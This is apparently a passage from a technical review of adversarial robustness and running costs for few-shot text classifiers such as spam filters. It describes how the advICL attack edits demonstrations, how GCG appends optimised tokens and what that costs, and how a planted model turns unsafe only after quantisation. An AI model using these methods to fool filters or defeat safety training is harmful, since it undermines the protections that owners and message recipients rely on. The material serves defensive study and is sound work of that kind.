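Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argue in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that development-set labels should count as data, since the builder could have trained on them instead. They call a method "true few-shot learning" only when the builder makes every choice using the small training set alone. They call it "tuned few-shot learning" when the builder relies on a large development set, and they want researchers to compare tuned methods with ordinary training on the same total number of labels.

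The development set in LM-BFF doubled the number of labels from 32 to 64 on SST-2 with K = 16. Gao and colleagues used it to pick the best of 90 candidates, since they tried three learning rates and three batch sizes and checked each of the nine combinations ten times during training.

Other tests used prompt-based fine-tuning with no development set and with one ten times the size of the training set. They covered SST-2, SNLI (entailment), TREC (question types) and MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing).

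| Development set | Total labels, SST-2 | SST-2 | SNLI | TREC | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 92.1 | 75.3 | 84.8 | 70.2 |
| Same size as training set | 64 | 92.7 | 77.2 | 84.8 | 74.5 |
| Ten times as large | 352 | 93.0 | 79.7 | 89.3 | 80.9 |

All three rows describe classifiers with K = 16, but the average score rises from 80.6 in the top row to 85.7 in the bottom row, purely because the builder had more labels for choosing settings. Gao and colleagues saw this as a reason to keep the development set no larger than the training set.

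Nookala and colleagues, citing Perez and colleagues, use the settings that Gao and colleagues recommended instead of a development set. But Gao and colleagues had chosen their range of settings in pilot experiments on SST-2, which is one of the two tasks in the test of K, and SNLI, which closely resembles the other. The classifier listed at K = 16 therefore benefited indirectly from more than 16 labels per class, though there is no way to tell how many more.

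### Can a builder manage without a development set?

Perez and colleagues tested how well a prompt can be chosen using five examples. Their models completed factual statements such as "The birthplace of Dante was", and each kind of fact had about 12 candidate wordings. They scored each wording by hiding one example at a time, showing the model the other four, and measuring the probability it assigned to the hidden answer.

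The wordings chosen this way were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones. For most of the models, they beat a randomly chosen wording only about 56 per cent of the time and had a 27 per cent chance of losing around 13 per cent in accuracy. The experiment used only five examples and tested factual knowledge rather than message filtering, but it shows how unreliable a choice based on a handful of labels can be.

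Schick and Schütze replied that the builder doesn't have to choose a single prompt. They wrote 23 prompts for each of three tasks and trained PET with 10 or 100 labels in total. PET consistently did better than the best single prompt, and four prompts did nearly as well as all 23. PET's performance barely dropped even when more than half the prompts were random nonsense. PET needed 1,000 unlabelled texts for distillation, although machine-generated texts usually worked about as well.

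On RAFT, which has no development set to tune on, PET averaged 69.6, against 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for people without special training. Liu and colleagues later reached 75.8 with the same 50 labels per task. But on detecting hateful tweets, the RAFT task most like a message filter, PET scored only 48.3, against 72.2 for people. None of these tests involved attacks.

Even if a defence trains well without labels, the owner of a filter also needs them to test whether it works. Schick and Schütze acknowledge that nobody knows in advance how well PET will do on a new task. Measuring an adversarial accuracy of about 60 per cent to within 3 percentage points takes about 1,000 attacked messages with checked labels, about twice the number of training labels at K = 256.

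Nookala and colleagues write that adding examples goes against the premise of few-shot learning. But K = 256 takes only 768 labels for MNLI, or 0.2 per cent of its training set, and Brown and colleagues say that thousands or more are usually required. For RTE, however, the same K would use a fifth of the roughly 2,500 available labels.

Researchers need a definition of "few-shot" to compare methods fairly. The owner of a spam filter can ignore it and spend an afternoon labelling more examples, but an owner who needs doctors or lawyers to label may have to stay near 16 examples per class.

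### Choosing examples instead of adding them

Nookala and colleagues drew their labelled examples at random, and a careful choice might achieve more with fewer labels. In active learning, a common method, the classifier selects the texts it would learn most from, often those it is least certain about, and a person labels only those. In the TikTok experiments, however, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* found no reliable advantage over random sampling. The researchers had already filtered the comments, which may have removed many of the uninformative ones that active learning helps avoid.

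The builder could also label the disguised messages that got past the current filter. Recipients who report spam would supply some of them without anyone reading 12,800 messages. The 480 extra SST-2 labels in the 2023 test were all for ordinary sentences, so the test doesn't measure how much 50 labelled disguised messages would help. They might help more than several hundred more ordinary messages, but only against similar disguises.

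### In-context learning pays for every example again

With in-context learning, each 100-token demonstration costs 93 cents to label and then adds $200 a day, or $73,000 a year, to the message filter's bill at the assumed token price.

The bill of $25,800 a day for 128 demonstrations assumes that the owner pays full price for every token. Many providers charge less for cached tokens, those at the start of an input that the model has recently processed. If the discount is d, the filter pays for

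$$100 + 100\,k\,(1 - d)$$

full-price tokens per message with k demonstrations. Discounts differ between providers and change over time, so the table gives the daily bill at several assumed levels, leaving out any charge for storing the cached results.

| Discount on cached tokens | 8 demonstrations | 128 demonstrations | 512 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,800 | $25,800 | $102,600 |
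| 50 per cent | $1,000 | $13,000 | $51,400 |
| 75 per cent | $600 | $6,600 | $25,800 |
| 90 per cent | $360 | $2,760 | $10,440 |

Even at a 90 per cent discount, running the filter with 128 demonstrations costs nearly 14 times as much as processing the message text alone. At K = 256, the daily bill would be more than 20 times the one-off cost of the 480 extra labels.

Caching generally works only if the demonstrations come first and stay the same for every message. A filter that uses it therefore can't look up the most similar labelled examples for each new message, which is one of the better-supported ways of choosing demonstrations. But eight demonstrations chosen for each message cost $1,800 a day at full price, which is less than 128 fixed ones cost at a 90 per cent caching discount.

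The filter could also classify several messages in one request, as Pipal and colleagues recommend for research data. With 25 messages per request, each message's share of the 128 demonstrations falls to 512 tokens, and the bill falls to about $1,220 a day without caching. Collecting 25 messages adds a delay of about two seconds at twelve messages a second. Security is a bigger problem than the delay, because the model would read a spammer's message together with 24 others, and wording in one message could affect the answers for the rest.

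### An attack on the examples

Demonstrations give an attacker something else to alter. In *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced advICL, an attack that edits only the text of the demonstrations and leaves their labels and the message unchanged.

The attack program first finds the words in the demonstrations that matter most to the prediction. For each one it tries inserting, deleting or swapping characters, or replacing the whole word, and keeps the edit that most reduces the score of the correct answer. It continues until the prediction changes or it runs out of attempts. Each edited demonstration must stay similar in meaning to the original, as measured by a program.

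The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, against LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. DBpedia is a topic-classification task.

| Task | 1 demonstration | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 59.39 | 91.33 | 97.72 |
| TREC | 41.95 | 78.43 | 90.75 |
| RTE | 77.63 | 99.66 | 100.00 |
| SST-2 | 41.90 | 44.01 | 56.42 |

More demonstrations give the attacker more words to edit, and only one combination of edits has to work. The similarity limit applies to each demonstration separately, so eight demonstrations of equal length allow roughly eight times as much change as one.

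The SST-2 row exaggerates the harm of adding demonstrations. Going from one demonstration to eight raised clean accuracy from 69.0 to 92.2 per cent, while accuracy under attack stayed at about 40 per cent. The attack success rate rose because clean accuracy rose. On DBpedia, by contrast, accuracy under attack fell from 28.8 to 1.8 per cent.

In its basic form, advICL tailors the edits to one message, so the attacker has to know the message in advance. Wang, Liu and colleagues also made a version that searches for edits that work on a small set of texts at once. On DBpedia, it reached a success rate of 72.32 per cent on texts outside that set.

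A spammer can't use either version if the owner keeps 128 checked messages in a file that outsiders can't change. The danger is greater if the filter draws its demonstrations from recent traffic or user reports, because then the spammer can write some of them, and a person who checks only the labels would find nothing wrong. The experiments don't show whether extra demonstrations help or harm when the spammer disguises the message being classified, since advICL never alters that message.

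### Correct examples can still do harm

In-context learning can fail even when nobody has tampered with the text and every label is right. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) rewrote demonstrations and updated the labels to match. For example, they changed "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" to "I can't say", and changed its label from positive to negative. Some earlier attacks changed a text's meaning but kept its old label, so wrong labels could have caused part of the damage.

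They gave each model 32 demonstrations from SST-2 and repeated the test with 100 random selections. When they rewrote all 32, Llama-2-7B's accuracy on ordinary sentences fell from 96.4 to 56.9 per cent, and the newer Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 98.2 to 66.0 per cent. Some models did worse than they had with no demonstrations. The largest models from two recent families, Gemma-4 and Qwen-3.5, were almost unaffected.

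Qiu and colleagues think the smaller models learn the wrong rule. After many examples with "can't", a model may treat reversing the apparent sentiment as part of the task and reverse it for ordinary sentences too. Replacing demonstrations with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east" did much less damage, which suggests that the models hadn't simply lost track of the task.

A few unusual examples did little harm. Llama-2-7B still scored 94.7 per cent with 16 of the 32 examples rewritten at random, but its accuracy fell sharply to 72.9 per cent with 28 rewritten. Placing those 28 at the end, nearest the sentence to be classified, reduced it to 58.1 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, however, did better with this placement than with a random one, so no single order is safe for every model.

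If a builder fills the prompt with disguised spam, a small model could mistake ordinary messages for spam because they share some of the wording, even if every example is labelled correctly. Mixing disguised and ordinary examples should reduce the risk, as should using a larger model.

Qiu and colleagues define the usefulness of a demonstration by what happens when it is removed:

$$\text{usefulness} = \text{error rate without it} - \text{error rate with it}$$

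A negative value means the demonstration does harm. For 32 demonstrations and 1,000 test messages, a builder could estimate the values for about $210 at the assumed token price, without caching. The test messages need correct labels and can't be among the demonstrations, so the builder would have to label 1,000 more messages to evaluate the 32 demonstrations.

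## Does a larger model resist attacks better, and what does it cost to run?

A larger model needs no extra text, labels or prompts. Its main drawback is that it uses more computation and memory for as long as the filter runs. To test the effect of size, Nookala and colleagues used LM-BFF to train four versions of ALBERT with 64 labelled examples per class. The table shows the models' average accuracy and the relative drops calculated from it, all in per cent.

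| Parameters | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked | Relative drop | MNLI, clean | MNLI, attacked | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million | 85.6 | 34.2 | 60.0 | 52.5 | 32.9 | 37.3 |
| 18 million | 88.0 | 36.4 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| 60 million | 89.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 | 67.4 | 39.3 | 41.7 |
| 235 million | 94.0 | 54.1 | 42.4 | 76.7 | 47.1 | 38.6 |

Size clearly helped on SST-2, where the largest model scored 20 points higher under attack than the smallest. With only 148 sentences, chance could produce a difference of about 11 points. The 14-point gain on matched MNLI is closer to that limit.

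As the model grew, the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy narrowed on SST-2 but widened on MNLI, although Nookala and colleagues write that it narrows on both tasks. On MNLI the gap went from 19.6 points to 29.6, and the relative drop was slightly larger for the biggest model than for the smallest.

The MNLI result isn't very firm. In a separate comparison, what appears to be the same classifier (ALBERT-xxlarge, trained with LM-BFF on 64 labels per class) scored 51.6 per cent under attack instead of 47.1. With that score, the relative drop would be 33.4 per cent, and the larger model would seem to resist attacks better on MNLI too.

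The smallest model scored slightly below the 33.3 per cent expected from random guessing among three classes on MNLI. On SST-2 it scored much lower than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which can happen because every automatic attack in AdvGLUE had already fooled other models.

### Is it cheaper to change the encoder?

Nookala and colleagues also kept the training method fixed and changed the encoder, the pre-trained model that turns text into numbers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

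| Encoder | Parameters | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked | MNLI, clean | MNLI, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 334 million | 89.8 | 29.9 | 57.8 | 35.5 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 93.5 | 58.8 | 77.5 | 53.5 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 235 million | 94.4 | 54.1 | 77.5 | 51.6 |

BERT-large has 28 times as many parameters as the smallest ALBERT, yet it scored 4 points lower on attacked SST-2 sentences. RoBERTa-large is almost the same size as BERT-large but scored 29 points higher on SST-2 and 18 points higher on MNLI. Nookala and colleagues think the difference comes from how the encoders were pre-trained, since the fine-tuning was the same.

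RoBERTa-large also beat ALBERT-xxlarge under attack, by 4.7 points on SST-2 and 1.9 on MNLI. Differences this small could be due to chance, but the test probably favours ALBERT, because AdvGLUE's makers had used RoBERTa as a target and not ALBERT. Nookala and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may be ahead because it has 34 per cent more parameters. It has 51 per cent more (ALBERT has 34 per cent fewer), but it needs much less computation per message.

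ALBERT saves memory by using the same weights in every layer. According to *ALBERT* (2019), the paper that introduced the model, the version resembling BERT-large has 18 times fewer parameters but trains only about 1.7 times faster. ALBERT-xxlarge, which has much wider layers, trains significantly more slowly than BERT-large, according to a summary of the paper by the speech-recognition company AssemblyAI.

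ALBERT-xxlarge passes each token through the same layer of about 200 million weights 12 times, which takes as much arithmetic as using 2.4 billion separate weights once. RoBERTa-large has 24 different layers with about 300 million weights in total, and uses each weight once per token. ALBERT-xxlarge therefore does about eight times as much arithmetic per token, although it takes up a third less memory.

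In these tests, switching from BERT-large to RoBERTa-large improved resistance to attack more than moving from the smallest ALBERT to the largest. The switch added almost no computation, while enlarging ALBERT multiplied it by about 28. Few builders would start from BERT-large today, so most can't expect such a large gain. Still, comparing several encoders of similar size takes only a few short training runs and a set of attacked messages.

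### Larger classifiers under a stronger attack

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested much larger models and attacked each one directly. They used two families of open models, Pythia (up to 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They fine-tuned every classifier on 20,000 labelled examples, so none were few-shot.

There were six classification tasks. Two were ordinary ones, detecting spam emails and judging whether film reviews from the website IMDB were positive. Two required the model to choose the more helpful or the more harmless of two chatbot conversations. In the last two, which the researchers designed themselves, the model checked whether two passwords matched or decided which of two words was longer. (They ran only the first four on Qwen2.5.)

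The attacks add meaningless words to the end of a text. In one example, an email about a failed download ends with "honesty debtors rheumatoid stick" and several more such words. The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens and improves them repeatedly. At each step it uses the model's weights to find promising replacements for single tokens, tries 128 of them and keeps the best. BEAST, a weaker attack, builds a 25-token ending one token at a time and doesn't need the weights.

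Among models without defensive training, size had no consistent effect on resistance to attacks. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 per cent of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted attacks better on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam, and the effect on helpfulness was unclear.

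The Pythia results may differ from the ALBERT results partly because Pythia was trained on more labelled examples. With 20,000 examples, even the smallest Pythia model, with 7.6 million parameters, classified 98 per cent of ordinary emails correctly, so a larger model had little left to learn about the task. ALBERT had only 64 examples per class, and enlarging it raised clean accuracy by 8 points on SST-2 and 24 on MNLI. Some of its gain under attack may come from learning the task better. If so, a larger model would help more when labels are scarce, but neither experiment tests this directly.

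Size also helps some newer models more than others. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports that, on altered mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-32B lost 12.7 points of accuracy and Llama-3.1-70B lost 11.5, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B each lost about 16. But these results may not apply to classification, and Sultana and colleagues' rewriting attack fooled Llama-3-70B at least 61 per cent of the time.

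Howe and colleagues found that larger models always take more computation to attack, because the attacker has to run the model many times. The extra computation costs little. Ten GCG steps against a model with 7 billion parameters require about 1,280 passes, which take 18 seconds for a 100-token message on a processor that performs 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At the $2 per processor-hour assumed earlier, the attack costs one cent, and the spammer can send the resulting message to many people. This attacker needs a copy of the filter's weights, or a model similar enough for the attack to transfer.

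### Size and adversarial training

Size helped more clearly once the classifiers were trained on attacked examples. In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and the original data. They also strengthened the attack from round to round, from 8 GCG steps to 64.

After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks fell from above 90 per cent to below 20 per cent, and further rounds brought it below 5 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance, but each round took so much more computation that they used more in total.

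For a model with 7 billion parameters and 100-token messages, five rounds would take about 4.6 million passes, nearly all of them spent searching for attacks. That is as much computation as four and a half days of the message filter's normal traffic, and it would cost about $36 at the same assumed speed and price. Labels are a bigger obstacle than computation for a few-shot builder, because 64 examples in each of two classes provide only 128 texts to attack, while Howe and colleagues could draw on 20,000.

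Models of every size that trained against GCG also resisted BEAST better, but training against one attack can still leave a model open to others. When the attacker inserted the extra words nine tenths of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their resistance and small ones kept less. When the words came at the beginning, no model resisted reliably. A spammer can put the words anywhere, so the training examples need to vary where they appear.

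Howe and colleagues then compared what the two sides spend. For each Pythia model on the spam task, they measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2 per cent success rate as the defender spends more on adversarial training. Roughly, if D is the defender's computation and A the attacker's, then

$$A \propto D^{s}, \qquad s < 1$$

For example, if s were 0.5, doubling the defender's computation would increase the computation the attacker needs by only 41 per cent. At every model size tested, the attacker gained if both sides doubled their computation.

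With larger models, the same spending on defence forced the attacker to spend more. Howe and colleagues suggest that the defender could eventually have the advantage if this trend continues, but none of their models had reached that point. The comparison also doesn't account for the filter's owner paying for adversarial training only once per version of the model, while the attacker pays for every new wording.

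### A theory linking size to resistance

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, offer a mathematical argument that larger models resist attacks better when they learn from demonstrations in the input. Their result limits how much error an attacker can cause:

$$\text{worst-case error} \le \text{ordinary error} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{k}} + \text{a term of order } \frac{1}{k}$$

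Here ρ is the strength of the attack, d is the number of values in each input, and k is the number of demonstrations. The paper measures the model's capacity by m, the width of each attention head. An attention head is the part of the model that compares one piece of the input with another. C₁ and C₂ are constants that don't depend on ρ, m or k.

If the owner will accept an extra error of ε from the term with m, the strongest tolerable attack is

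$$\rho = \frac{\varepsilon}{C_1}\sqrt{\frac{m}{d}}$$

Making the heads four times as wide lets the model tolerate an attack twice as strong. But the term with k doesn't shrink as the width m grows, so with a fixed number of demonstrations, the guarantee stops improving beyond some width.

Zhang and colleagues also state that the number of extra demonstrations needed grows with ρ². Their simulations fit this, and larger models needed fewer extra demonstrations for the same attack. But the bound points to growth with ρ⁴, because doubling ρ quadruples ρ²/√k, and offsetting that takes 16 times as many demonstrations.

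The argument relies on a very simplified model with a single layer and a simpler form of attention than real language models use. Every task is a linear rule with random noise, so the model predicts a number instead of a class. After ideal training, its predictions match those of ridge regression, a standard way of fitting such a rule while keeping the weights small. The attacker changes which rules the model has to learn, not the wording of a message.

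The link between size and resistance is also partly an assumption. The lemma that limits how far a prediction can move includes the number of demonstrations but not m. The factor √(d/m) enters the proof later, through what Zhang and colleagues call "scaling assumptions". They checked their derivations with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but this can't show that the assumptions hold for real models.

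They also tested 21 real models with up to 7 billion parameters. The models classified texts as safe or unsafe after seeing a few labelled demonstrations, some with the wrong label. Each model's score is the largest share of wrong labels at which its accuracy stays above 70 per cent. The table gives these percentages for one family, Qwen2.5-Instruct.

| Parameters | Layers | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
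|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 24 | 37 | 44 |
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 40 | 51 |
| 3 billion | 36 | 60 | 59 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 57 | 47 |

The 3-billion-parameter model slightly beat the 7-billion-parameter model with four demonstrations, and beat it by 12 points with eight. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the smaller model having more layers, which they count as extra capacity. That explanation doesn't hold for the Cerebras-GPT family, where a model with 12 layers scored 30 per cent and one with 24 layers scored 20 per cent. In all three families with usable models, a smaller model beat the largest usable one.

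Some of the scores are hard to interpret because they are above 50 per cent, although the paper describes flipping at most half of the labels. A model that still answers correctly when most of its demonstrations are wrong must be ignoring them and relying on what it already knows. This protects it against bad labels, but it would also learn little from good ones. The experiment never alters the message being classified, so it has little bearing on disguised spam.

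### What a larger model costs to run

Howe and colleagues use a standard estimate of about two operations per parameter per token for processing text. The table applies this estimate to the message filter's million messages a day. For ALBERT and RoBERTa, it counts only the parameters in their layers, and it counts ALBERT's weights each time the model uses them. It assumes two bytes per parameter and 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

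| Model | Memory for the weights | Operations per message | Processor time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.7 GB | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 10 minutes |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 0.5 GB | 4.8 × 10¹¹ | 80 minutes |
| 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 1.4 × 10¹² | 3.9 hours |
| 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 39 hours |

Each of the first three models fits easily on one large graphics processor, which has about 80 gigabytes of memory and costs $48 a day to rent at $2 an hour. A model with 7 billion parameters needs more than 20 times as much computation as RoBERTa-large, but the bill stays the same because RoBERTa-large leaves the processor mostly idle. The 70-billion-parameter model needs at least two processors to hold its weights. Two would be in use about 80 per cent of the time on average, which leaves too little spare capacity for busy periods, so the owner might rent four for $192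 a day.

None of these models delays a message noticeably if it only has to output one word. Reading 100 tokens takes about 14 milliseconds for a model with 7 billion parameters, and about 70 milliseconds for one with 70 billion running on two processors. Reasoning models are much slower because they write out intermediate steps before answering. To write each token, the processor has to read all the weights from memory, which takes 7 milliseconds for a 14-gigabyte model if the memory delivers 2 terabytes a second, so 300 tokens of reasoning would add about two seconds.

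On a paid service, 300 tokens of reasoning per message would also cost $3,000 a day at the $10 per million output tokens assumed earlier, compared with $200 for reading the messages. Howe and colleagues cite evidence that extra computation at this stage can make models more robust, so some owners may consider reserving it for suspicious messages.

In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) measured how much electricity different classifiers use. The main test was sorting public comments on the choice of a German nuclear-waste site into 14 categories. They trained simple statistical classifiers on 189 comments and tested them on another 189. The language models received no examples.

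Energy use per test run ranged from less than a thousandth of a watt-hour to more than a kilowatt-hour. If each message took as much energy as a comment in those runs, and electricity cost an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million messages would cost less than a cent at the low end and about $800 at the high end. Qwen2.5-7B used about a seventh as much energy as the 72-billion-parameter version, but its accuracy was 7 points lower.

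The language models were no more accurate than the simple classifiers, which were the cheapest option, and some were less accurate. This was a few-shot comparison, since the simple classifiers had only 13 or 14 labelled examples per category on average. But Zschache and Hartwig didn't test attacks, and a classifier that relies on particular words or letter combinations may be easy to fool with misspellings.

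The type of model also affects energy use. *Towards Sustainable NLP* (2025) found that energy per prompt rises in proportion to the number of parameters, but that models with a separate encoder and decoder typically use less than decoder-only models of similar size. Flan-T5, an encoder-decoder model, used less energy than Llama models of similar size and was often more accurate. This difference would save little money for the message filter, because a processor that draws 700 watts all day uses about $2.50 of electricity at the assumed price, and the $48 rental charge normally includes that electricity.

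### Own hardware or a paid service?

Renting one processor for $48 a day works out to 48 cents per million tokens of message text. That is less than a quarter of the $2 assumed for the paid service, but more than twice the price of a service that charges 20 cents. Renting becomes cheaper than the $2 service above about 240,000 messages a day.

The rental figure leaves out some costs. An owner who can't let the filter fail needs a second processor, which doubles the bill to $96 a day. Somebody also has to install updates and watch for faults. If that takes four hours a month at $100 an hour, it adds about $13 a day. The paid service includes this work in its price, and it may offer a much stronger model than the owner could run.

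Other defences are much cheaper on hardware with spare capacity than on the paid service. The 7-billion-parameter filter keeps its processor busy for 3.9 hours a day. Running four prompts on each message would take less than 16 hours, so the bill would stay at $48 as long as the traffic had no sharp peaks. Adding a few demonstrations to the input would also leave the bill unchanged until the processor was full. On the paid service, four prompts would quadruple the bill.

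Falling prices favour the paid service or short rental contracts over buying hardware. If the price per token halved every year, three years of the $200-a-day service would cost about $128,000 instead of $219,000. An owner who had bought processors at the start would save nothing. Lower prices might also make a larger model affordable, but every switch means testing the filter against attacks again.

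Cheaper computation lowers the filter owner's bill, but it also helps attackers. If prices halve, a spammer who uses Dynamic Deceptor can try twice as many rewrites for the same money, so the filter won't necessarily be harder to beat.

### Does a compressed model keep its resistance?

An owner can reduce the cost of a large model by compressing it, most commonly through quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. At four bits per weight, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 35 gigabytes instead of 140 and fits on one processor. The filter's traffic would still need more than one processor unless quantisation also made the model faster.

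Most of the evidence suggests that quantisation does little harm, though none of it comes from few-shot text classifiers. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* found that quantisation had no significant effect on how well models solved altered mathematics problems. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found that it slightly improved models' resistance to attempts to make them ignore their safety training. The best method, AWQ, reduced the attack success rate by 15.9 per cent. *GenoArmory* (2025) found that storing weights and intermediate results in eight bits made some models of DNA sequences harder to attack and hardly affected others.

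Such a gain can overstate how well the model resists attacks. The jailbreak study found the largest improvements against attacks that use gradients, which show how the model's output responds to small changes. Rounding the weights may make the gradients less useful without removing the model's weaknesses. An attacker could then develop an attack on the original model and use it on the compressed one.

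Quantisation's effect on robustness may also depend on model size. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) tested 12 code-writing models before and after quantisation by changing characters, words and sentences in their inputs. Quantisation generally made models with 1 to 3 billion parameters more robust, but tended to make those with more than 7 billion less robust. The CodeGen family was an exception. If the pattern holds for classifiers, quantisation is riskiest for large models, where it saves the most money.

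Owners who download a model also have to consider tampering. An attacker can publish a model that behaves normally until someone quantises it, so testing only the full-precision version can miss the problem. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) measured this with Llama-3.2-3B. In the untouched model, jailbreaks succeeded 3.3 per cent of the time at full precision and 2.7 to 4.8 per cent in quantised versions. In a model altered with an earlier tampering method, the rate rose from 5.4 per cent at full precision to 82.1 per cent in eight-bit form.

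Pruning, which removes weights or whole parts of the network, seems to do more damage than quantisation. On the altered mathematics problems, pruned models did poorly while quantised ones stayed resistant. The parts that matter least for ordinary inputs may still help with unusual ones, and a builder who uses ordinary text to decide what to remove wouldn't notice the loss.

Distillation can also train a small model to imitate a single large one. In the jailbreak study, a distilled model's safety depended heavily on the data used for distillation. Two models distilled with suitable data had average attack success rates of 6.7 and 1.6 per cent. The equivalent for a message filter would be to include disguised messages among the texts the large model labels.

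*Evasion Attacks* (2026) tested a spam filter for text messages built on DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT. A few preset changes to the messages had only a limited effect on the filter's confidence. The experiment didn't search for changes that would fool this particular filter, as a spammer would, or include an undistilled model for comparison. A builder can compare the two versions by running the same 1,000 attacked messages through both, which takes less than a minute of processor time even for a model with 7 billion parameters.

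## Do other defences cost less?

The four measures give a classifier more text, prompts, labels or parameters, but none requires the builder to produce or detect attacked messages. Other defences deal with attacks directly. Some barely increase the cost of classifying a message, but none of the experiments below fine-tuned a text classifier on only 16 to 64 labels per class.

| Defence | Cost before deployment | Extra cost per message | Tested with few labels? |
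|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Several times ordinary training | None | No |
| Removing the strongest direction | 1.2 times ordinary training | About 10 per cent more time | No |
| Three defended models and a selector | Training all of them | At least three more passes | No |
| Correcting the message first | Writing a correction prompt | A second request, which writes out the whole message | Only on reasoning questions |
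| Reasoning before answering | None | Often hundreds of output tokens | Only on reasoning questions |
| Adversarial pretraining for many tasks | Very high, but shared | The demonstrations | Only in theory and on images |

### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, the builder looks for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)} \ell\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\right]$$

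Here x is a text, y is its label, f is the classifier, and ℓ is the penalty, averaged over the training examples. B(x) is the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may use. The inner maximum searches for the most damaging version, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty on it.

The search accounts for most of the cost. An ordinary update takes one forward pass, which computes the prediction, and one backward pass, which works out how to change each weight. If the search has S steps, the update needs about S extra forward and backward passes. The extra backward passes are cheaper, because they work out how to change the input and not the weights. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, count 6 operations per parameter and token for an ordinary update and 4 for each attack step.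 On that count, adversarial training multiplies the computation by

$$\frac{6 + 4S}{6} = 1 + \frac{2S}{3}$$

or about 6.3 times for eight steps. After training, the classifier runs as fast as an undefended one.

The search is harder for text than for images because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. Howe and colleagues therefore had to try 128 replacement tokens at every step. Latent adversarial training avoids this by leaving the words alone and making small changes to the numbers that represent them inside the network, so each step needs only one forward and one backward pass. Even so, eight attack steps take about two thirds of the computation.

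He and colleagues reduce the cost in two ways. They freeze the model's weights and train only a small correction to its internal numbers, which has at most 0.02 per cent as many parameters as the model. They also search for attacks on a smaller copy of the model, then use those attacks to train the full model. To make the copy, they remove the quarter of neurons that least affect the penalty from the feed-forward blocks, the parts that process each token separately.

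The table shows the GCG attack's success rate, in per cent, with ten tokens added to the end of each text. Each result comes from 100 texts. Computation is in trillions of operations per 512-token training example, for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Computation | Reviews, Llama-3.1-8B | Reviews, Qwen2.5-3B | Reviews, Pythia-1.4B | Spam, Pythia-1.4B | Passwords, Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
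| No defence | – | 97 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 92 |
| Attacks on tokens | 3,750 | 58 | 35 | 19 | 11 | 4 |
| Latent | 167 | 2 | 10 | 14 | 29 | 88 |
| Cheaper latent | 140 | 15 | 26 | 33 | 8 | 52 |

On film reviews, the lower-compute method reduced computation by 16 per cent for Llama, 41 per cent for Qwen and 31 per cent for Pythia, an average of 29.6 per cent, but attacks succeeded 13 to 19 points more often than after full latent training. On spam, it did better than full latent training by 21 points. It also did better on spam when it searched on the trimmed copy rather than the full model, perhaps because trimming removed neurons that had little to do with the task.

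The reported saving for Llama may be too low. The researchers' formula gives that figure only if the search runs on the full model. If the search runs with a quarter of the neurons removed, the formula gives a saving of about 29 per cent. Removing many more neurons doesn't work. With half removed, attacks on Pythia's film-review classifier succeeded 89 per cent of the time.

The password texts are only 12 to 20 tokens long, so ten extra tokens make up a large part of what the classifier reads. Latent training barely helped on these texts, but training on real token attacks worked well. Much text-message spam is also short, so a filter for it may need training on real token attacks, which takes more compute.

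The cheaper method saves very little computation for someone building a few-shot classifier. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter filter trains for 1,000 steps on batches of eight 100-token messages. Latent adversarial training would take about 40 minutes on one processor and cost $1.35, and the cheaper method would cost about 40 cents less.

The memory saving is more useful. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, peak memory fell from 56 gigabytes to 15. If memory grows in proportion to model size, full latent training of the 7-billion-parameter filter would need about 128 gigabytes, too much for the 80-gigabyte processor assumed earlier. The lower-memory method would need about 33.

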